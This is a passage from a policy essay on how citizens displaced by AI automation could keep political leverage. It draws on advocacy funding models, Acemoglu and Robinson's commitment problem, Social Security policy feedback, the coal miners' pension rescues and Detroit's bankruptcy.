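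Groups that rely on government money have much less protection. For more than twenty years, the Justice Department had paid nonprofits to explain the law to people in immigration detention. It cancelled the main contract in April 2025 and said it would run the programme itself. That July a judge dismissed the nonprofits' lawsuit because they lacked standing (the right to bring the case). A year after the cancellation, people who had worked on the programme told Law360 that the department had taken no steps to run it (*DOJ's In-House Detention Legal Aid Plan Is MIA*, 2026). The nonprofits had appealed, but detainees went without the explanations in the meantime.

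In the European Union, the argument has been about whether public money should pay for campaigning at all. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, spends roughly €15 million a year on environmental groups' running costs through its LIFE programme. Some of the work plans the groups submitted included lobbying members of the European Parliament, and centre-right members accused the Commission of paying groups to lobby for its own proposals. The Commission told the groups in late 2024 to stop using the grants for that kind of lobbying, and conceded in April 2025 that some of the plans had been inappropriate. The groups replied that they had written the plans themselves and that industry spends far more on lobbying.

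The complaint is serious, because a government that pays its own supporters can make its policies look more popular than they are. But an outright ban on such funding would leave companies free to lobby and make environmental groups dependent on private donors. A motion against LIFE's funding plan failed in a parliamentary committee by one vote in March 2025. In June the Parliament's leaders agreed to set up a working group to examine grants to nonprofits, and in July the Commission proposed to stop running LIFE as a separate programme from 2028. The Parliament and the member states have to agree on any new budget, so the groups depend for funding on the politicians they want to persuade.

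### Levies for consumer advocates

Annual grants are the easiest funding to cut off, because a legislature can end them by leaving them out of the next budget. The Protection and Advocacy agencies face this risk every year. A levy written into law can be more durable.

American states have used levies to pay for people who argue against higher utility bills. Most households can't choose who delivers their electricity, so they resemble the citizen in the exit-voice game who cannot leave. A state commission sets the price, and the company sends lawyers and economists to argue for a higher one. No single household would hire an expert to save $50 a year, so since the 1970s most states have set up an office to argue on behalf of all households.

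Pennsylvania funds its Office of Consumer Advocate by charging utilities. The law limits the office's budget to 0.05% of the utilities' revenue in the state, or 5 cents on a $100 bill. Customers probably pay the charge in the end, but they don't have to organize a collection, and none of them can leave the paying to others. At the same rate, a levy on AI companies with a combined annual revenue of $1 trillion would raise $500 million a year.

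Research suggests consumer advocates make a difference. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) examined American electricity rate cases and found that regulators allowed companies lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. States that set up advocates may also have had tougher regulators, so it is hard to know how much of the difference the advocates caused. Stephen Littlechild (2009) studied Florida, where the Office of Public Counsel negotiated directly with utilities. Between 1976 and 2002, settlements involving the office accounted for more than three-quarters of the rate reductions from reviews of utilities' earnings, worth nearly $4 billion to customers. Littlechild thought most of these reductions would not have happened otherwise.

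These offices work because a commission has to hear them and has the legal power to refuse a price increase. An advocate for people without jobs could have the same budget but no comparable body to appear before. Politicians also keep some control over the offices. Pennsylvania's legislature has to approve the consumer advocate's budget every year, even though the money comes from utilities, and Florida's legislature chooses the Public Counsel. A government that wanted less forceful advocacy could appoint a timid advocate without cutting the levy.

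Courts can also cut off a source of funding. California once ordered the utility PG&E to let a consumer group use spare space in its billing envelopes to ask customers for donations. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated the company's freedom of speech. The group survived but lost a cheap way to reach millions of potential members.

### Who uses Seattle's democracy vouchers?

Seattle gives residents vouchers for giving public money to local candidates, so officials don't choose who receives it. In 2015, voters approved a ten-year property tax to pay for the vouchers. Two property owners objected that the tax forced them to pay for speech they opposed, but Washington State's Supreme Court upheld the tax in 2019. In August 2025, voters renewed the programme for another ten years at about $4.5 million a year.

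Researchers have found a wider range of donors since the programme began. Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that people who used vouchers were less likely to be rich, and more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods, than people who gave their own money. But only about 8% of eligible residents used a voucher in 2019, and those who did were still older, whiter and better off than those who didn't. Residents had the money to give, but many didn't know about the vouchers, didn't follow local politics or didn't get round to using them.

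If people could also give such vouchers to advocacy groups, tens of thousands of people would notice when officials abolished the scheme. But the scheme would still depend on a tax, and officials could weaken it by excluding groups that criticize them or by letting inflation reduce each voucher's value.

### Endowments in more than one country

An endowment needs no annual vote or renewal, but the country where it is held can tax or freeze it. A sponsor could reduce this risk by keeping the money in several countries. If a $1 billion endowment were split equally among four countries, one hostile government could tax or freeze only $250 million.

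Soros founded and endowed the Central European University, and its money from outside Hungary kept it open but could not keep it in Hungary, where he most wanted it to work. In 2017 Hungary changed its higher education law in a way that stopped the university from enrolling students in Budapest on its American degrees. The university moved most of its teaching to Vienna and stayed there even after the EU's highest court ruled against the law in 2020.

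Money kept safely abroad counts as foreign funding when advocates bring it home, and the 39 countries in Dupuy, Ron and Prakash's study restricted foreign funding. Russia went further in 2015 and banned Soros's foundations as "undesirable", so Russians who took their grants risked prosecution. A sponsor would therefore need a separate endowment in each country to pay for work there, and each would be exposed to the government it was meant to influence. If a government seized the endowment in its country, the others could pay to publicize the seizure and support staff who had fled, but they could not easily pay anyone still inside the country to carry on.

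## Do protections won while people have leverage outlast it?

Workers who fear automation can still strike for a share of what AI produces, but an employer or government that agrees to pay them this year may stop once it no longer needs them. A sponsor who endows advocates has a similar problem, because the sponsor wants them to keep working after it has lost interest or influence.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Our Argument* (2006), a chapter from the book that sets out the theory of democracy Garfinkel used, describes this problem in general terms. A rich elite makes the laws, but ordinary citizens can occasionally threaten a revolution and use the threat to demand money. The threat will fade, because people seldom manage to organize on that scale. The elite will then have no reason to keep paying, so the citizens would not believe a promise of future payments. Economists call this a *commitment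 problem*.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people whose power is temporary should use it to change who makes the decisions. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, who campaigned for British workers to have the vote, called suffrage "a knife and fork question". Workers who demanded food might get it once, but the vote could help them secure it in later years too. An elite that fears revolution may grant the vote because citizens won't believe any lesser promise.

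Suppose a payment is worth 1 a year to the citizens, and they value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. After this year, they expect to be strong enough to demand the payment only one year in ten. A payment in every future year would be worth 9 today, so payments in a tenth of those years are worth 0.9, or 1.9 with this year's payment included. A vote that secured the payment every year would be worth 10. If a revolution would be worth 5 to them after the destruction it caused, they would turn down the payments but accept the vote.

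If AI removed the citizens' leverage permanently, payments that depended on it would be worth only 1. The vote would still be worth 10 if it lasted, but someone might abolish it or deprive it of any effect. If the chance of that is d each year, the vote is worth

1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − d)).

This comes to about 3.6 if d is 20% and 6.9 if d is 5%. The vote is worth more than the payment in both cases, but much of its value depends on whether anyone can defend it later.

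Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why democracies tend to survive. Overthrowing one is costly. Parties, unions and other organizations invest in democracy and fight to keep it. The majority may also gain more control over the army. Automation could weaken both the unions and the majority's control over the army. Citizens would then need other organizations to defend their institutions, and funded advocacy groups might be among them.

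Elites have trouble believing promises too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the research behind that year's economics prize, notes that reformers may offer to compensate an elite for giving up power but have no incentive to pay afterward. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), poor voters would like to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes, but can't commit to keeping that promise. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

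Spreading land or education more equally could help, because voters who own or earn more need less from later taxes. Widely held shares in AI companies might do the same, and would probably be harder to cancel than an annual payment like Alaska's dividend. But the rich may act before such a reform is complete, and Acemoglu and Robinson mention the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

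Critics doubt that this theory explains how Europe became democratic. University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that countries typically had no redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. Without such taxes, elites could hardly have raised the money for the payments they were supposedly able to offer. Tim Besley and Torsten Persson suggest that an elite may avoid building a tax system that others could later use against it. Rich countries now have such systems, but the systems rely heavily on taxing wages and purchases. People who want a system that can tax AI profits instead would have a better chance of getting it while governments still need them.

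### How Social Security created its own defenders

American pensioners have protected their incomes for decades without being able to strike. Campbell (2003), in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, attributes this to the growth of Social Security, the federal pension programme. In the 1950s it paid modest benefits to only some old people, and old people took less part in politics than younger adults did. As the programme grew, it gave them income and free time and made their well-being visibly depend on government decisions. It also gave them a shared identity, which helped parties and interest groups to recruit them. They defended the programme with votes, letters and donations, and it kept giving them the means to do so, a process political scientists call *policy feedback*.

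By the early 1980s old people were voting, donating to campaigns and contacting officials more than younger people did, according to Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to cut pensions for people who retired early and to delay cost-of-living increases. Old people sent Congress a surge of letters, and politicians soon dropped the proposals. Two decades later, old people fought President George W. Bush's plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts, and that plan also failed. Poorer pensioners depend on Social Security most and are more likely than richer ones to write to officials about it, though richer people usually write to officials more.

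They have sometimes lost. In 1983, when the programme was nearly out of money, Congress delayed a benefit increase by six months, began to tax some benefits and raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. But it phased in the higher age so slowly that nobody over 45 at the time had to wait longer. Younger workers, who were not yet thinking much about their pensions, bore most of the cost.

People who receive benefits don't always become politically active in defending them. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, reports that mothers on welfare participated in politics even less than their low incomes would predict. Their benefits were too small to help them participate, and caseworkers whose decisions seemed arbitrary taught them to distrust government as a whole. A payment for people displaced by AI could have the same effect if they had to prove their need repeatedly to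 suspicious officials. Campbell also says researchers still have trouble showing that programmes cause these changes in participation. For example, old people became healthier and better educated over the same decades, which probably also made them more politically active.

Once a programme gives people a secure income, they can pay for advocates themselves. AARP, the largest organization of older Americans, has about 38 million members, who pay up to $20 a year. It earns much more than it collects in dues by licensing its name to insurers and other companies that sell to those members. This gives AARP a financial interest in the insurance it endorses, but it can keep lobbying without foundation money.

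### Why do pensioners get more than children?

Children don't strike either, and they can't vote or lobby (Urban Institute, *Kids' Share*, 2025). *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age* (Smetters, 2026) estimates that the US federal government spent $43,700 per person aged 65 or over in fiscal 2025, $7,300 per person aged 26 to 64 and $4,300 per person under 26. The figures for the two younger groups would be higher with refundable tax credits, which pay people even if they owe no tax (Conversable Economist, *How Federal Spending is Distributed to the Elderly, Working Age, and Children*, 2026). *How Much Government Spending Goes to Children* (Peter G. Peterson Foundation) counts those credits and gives $40,050 per older adult and $6,860 per child for 2024. It projects that spending on children will fall from 8% of the federal budget to 6% by 2035.

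Federal figures exaggerate the difference between spending on older people and spending on children, because states and local governments pay for most schools. Across all levels of government, spending per older person was a little over twice spending per child in 2008, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Kids vs. seniors*. Older people also need more medical care, and parents pay most of the cost of raising a child.

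Votes may not explain the remaining gap. Most pensioners paid payroll taxes for decades, and the Economic Policy Institute describes their pensions as a return on those contributions. People who believe they have earned a benefit will also defend it more confidently. But contributions can't explain all the spending. Smetters notes that almost 45% of the funding for Medicare, the health programme for old people, comes from general revenue, and that many retirees have received more than they paid in.

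Smetters argues that middle-aged workers' votes are decisive. A 50-year-old might have another $100,000 to pay in payroll taxes and expect benefits worth $200,000. She can't recover what she has already paid, so she gains by keeping the programme, even if she would have done better by investing the money from the start. Workers like her vote with the pensioners, and together they outnumber the young. Adults have no similar self-interest in paying for children, because nobody expects to become a child again.

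If this is right, pensioners are safe largely because working people expect to join them. Payments to people displaced by AI would have the same kind of support while many workers thought they might be displaced too. That support could disappear if the remaining workers felt secure.

### Coal miners and the pension rescues

Coal miners once had great economic leverage. When they stopped work across the United States in 1946, the federal government seized the mines and agreed with their union to set up welfare and retirement funds, financed by a charge on each ton of coal. The union later accepted machines that replaced many of its members, in return for a higher charge per ton. Employment in soft-coal mining fell from over 400,000 in 1950 to about 125,000 in 1969.

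When its union contract expired in 1988, the Pittston coal company stopped paying for the health care of about 1,500 retired miners, disabled miners and widows. They had no work to withhold, but the company's working miners went on strike the following year, partly on their behalf, for more than ten months. As the strike ended, the US labour secretary set up a commission, which recommended a law to secure retired miners' care. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia got such a law added to an energy bill that the first President Bush wanted, and Congress passed it in 1992. The law made coal companies, including some that had left the industry, pay for the care of about 120,000 retired miners and family members.

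The miners' pension fund ran into trouble later, as coal companies went bankrupt. By 2019, only around 50,000 Americans worked in coal mining. That December, Congress agreed to support the fund with Treasury money, which protected the pensions of about 92,000 people. Congress capped yearly transfers to the miners' health and pension funds at $750 million, less than 0.02% of federal spending.

In 2021 Congress spent far more on multi-employer pension plans, where many companies in an industry pay into a single fund. When some of the companies close, the remaining ones have to support retirees who never worked for them. The American Rescue Plan gave failing plans money they did not have to repay. That summer the government estimated that about $94 billion would go to more than 200 plans with over three million members. The largest grant, about $36 billion, went to Central States, a fund for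 members of the Teamsters union, many of them truck drivers. The fund covered more than 350,000 people, whose pensions might otherwise have fallen by about 60%.

Surviving unions deserve much of the credit. They kept in touch with retirees, brought them to Washington and lobbied for the same bills for years. Geography also helped. Every state has two senators regardless of population, so miners concentrated in West Virginia had more influence than their numbers alone would have given them. In 2019 the miners also had the support of Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who led the Senate's Republican majority and faced re-election the next year.

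The larger rescue depended on an election. The House had passed a pension bill in 2019, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats took control of the Senate by winning two close races in Georgia in January 2021 and passed the rescue two months later by 50 votes to 49.

Legal promises gave less protection. Pittston's duty to its retirees had ended when its contract expired. Federal law had generally barred pension plans from cutting benefits that members had already earned, but in 2014 Congress allowed failing multi-employer plans to cut them. Three years later, a fund for Teamsters in New York State cut retirees' pensions by 29%, and the retirees did not get the money back until the 2021 rescue.

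### What Detroit's retirees lost

Detroit's retired city workers lost part of what the city had promised them, even though they had unions, votes and a state constitution that protected their pensions. The city's population had fallen by more than half since 1950, and it could not raise enough in taxes to pay its debts. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2013. That December a federal judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut pensions despite the state constitution.

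Most retired city workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions but lost more than half of those increases. The city also cut its promised funding for retirees' health care by roughly 90%. Foundations, the state and the city's art museum prevented deeper pension cuts by pledging about $816 million, in a deal that also spared the museum from selling its collection. The foundations helped by paying towards pensions, not by funding advocates.

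Detroit's residents kept the vote throughout, but it gave them little control. In November 2012, Michigan's voters repealed a law that let the state appoint managers to run troubled cities. Within weeks, legislators passed a replacement that included spending, so the state constitution prevented voters from repealing it in the same way. The governor then appointed a manager for Detroit, who took the city into bankruptcy with the governor's approval. The elected mayor and council stayed in office with much less power.

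### Should sponsors fund organizations early?

The miners' experience is a reason to start funding advocacy early. Retired miners relied on a union that earlier miners had built when the country needed their coal, and Pittston's strikers could still disrupt production. Policy feedback also takes time. Congress created Social Security in 1935, but old people did not become more politically active than younger people until the early 1980s. If AI removed most people's leverage within ten years, a sponsor who waited until it was gone could not expect a similar constituency to form in time. An organization of workers would also be useful even if AI left plenty of jobs, which makes funding one early less risky.

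Even if people kept the rights they won, those rights could come to matter less. Detroit's residents knew who had taken over their city, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible change, in which politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even tell them what the law is. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much. A workers' organization that had won a seat on an advisory board might keep it long after the board had stopped affecting decisions.

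The rich can also work around formal rights. Suppose a law costs a million citizens $10 each and gives 100 rich people $100,000 each. Each rich person has far more reason to spend money supporting the law than each citizen has to spend money opposing it, and 100 people are easier to organize than a million. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) shows that an elite may respond to democracy by spending more on lobbying, bribery or violence, and may cancel out some or all of citizens' gains. The paper calls the result "captured democracy". After the American Civil War, for example, the law freed enslaved people in the South and gave the men among them the vote. Landowners still preserved a low-wage plantation economy by using violence, limiting workers' movement and eventually disenfranchising most black voters.

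In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, giving citizens somewhat more democratic power can increase the elite's control, because the elite has more to fear from democracy and spends more to counter it. But once democratic institutions are strong enough, democracy can become permanent. The model is too simple to show how strong they must be, but it suggests sponsors should be wary of weak protections that alarm the rich without restraining them. Acemoglu and Robinson also think reforming several institutions at once can work better than reforming one. A campaign might therefore seek a tax on AI profits together with limits on political spending by the companies that would pay it.

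A more serious objection is that all these protected groups were minorities in a country where most working-age adults had jobs. In 2025 the United States had about 168 million people aged 26 to 64 and 62 million aged 65 or over, according to Smetters, or 2.7 younger adults for each older one. If employers no longer needed two-thirds of the younger group, the remaining 56 million would have to support 174 million people, or about three each. Paying $20,000 a year to the 112 million who lost their jobs would cost $2.2 trillion, nearly a third of all federal spending in 2025.

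AI might produce enough wealth to fund these payments, but the owners who paid most of the tax would not expect to need them. They would have no reason to defend the system the way a 50-year-old worker defends Social Security.

However, the 174 million would make up about three-quarters of Americans over 25. They would have enough votes to win almost any election, but winning would help them only if elections still decided who governed and elected officials could still tax AI companies. Early advocates might therefore do more good by protecting election rules, courts and the power to tax than by fighting over the size of the first payment. A later majority could raise a payment that was too low, but it might be unable to recover the power to tax.
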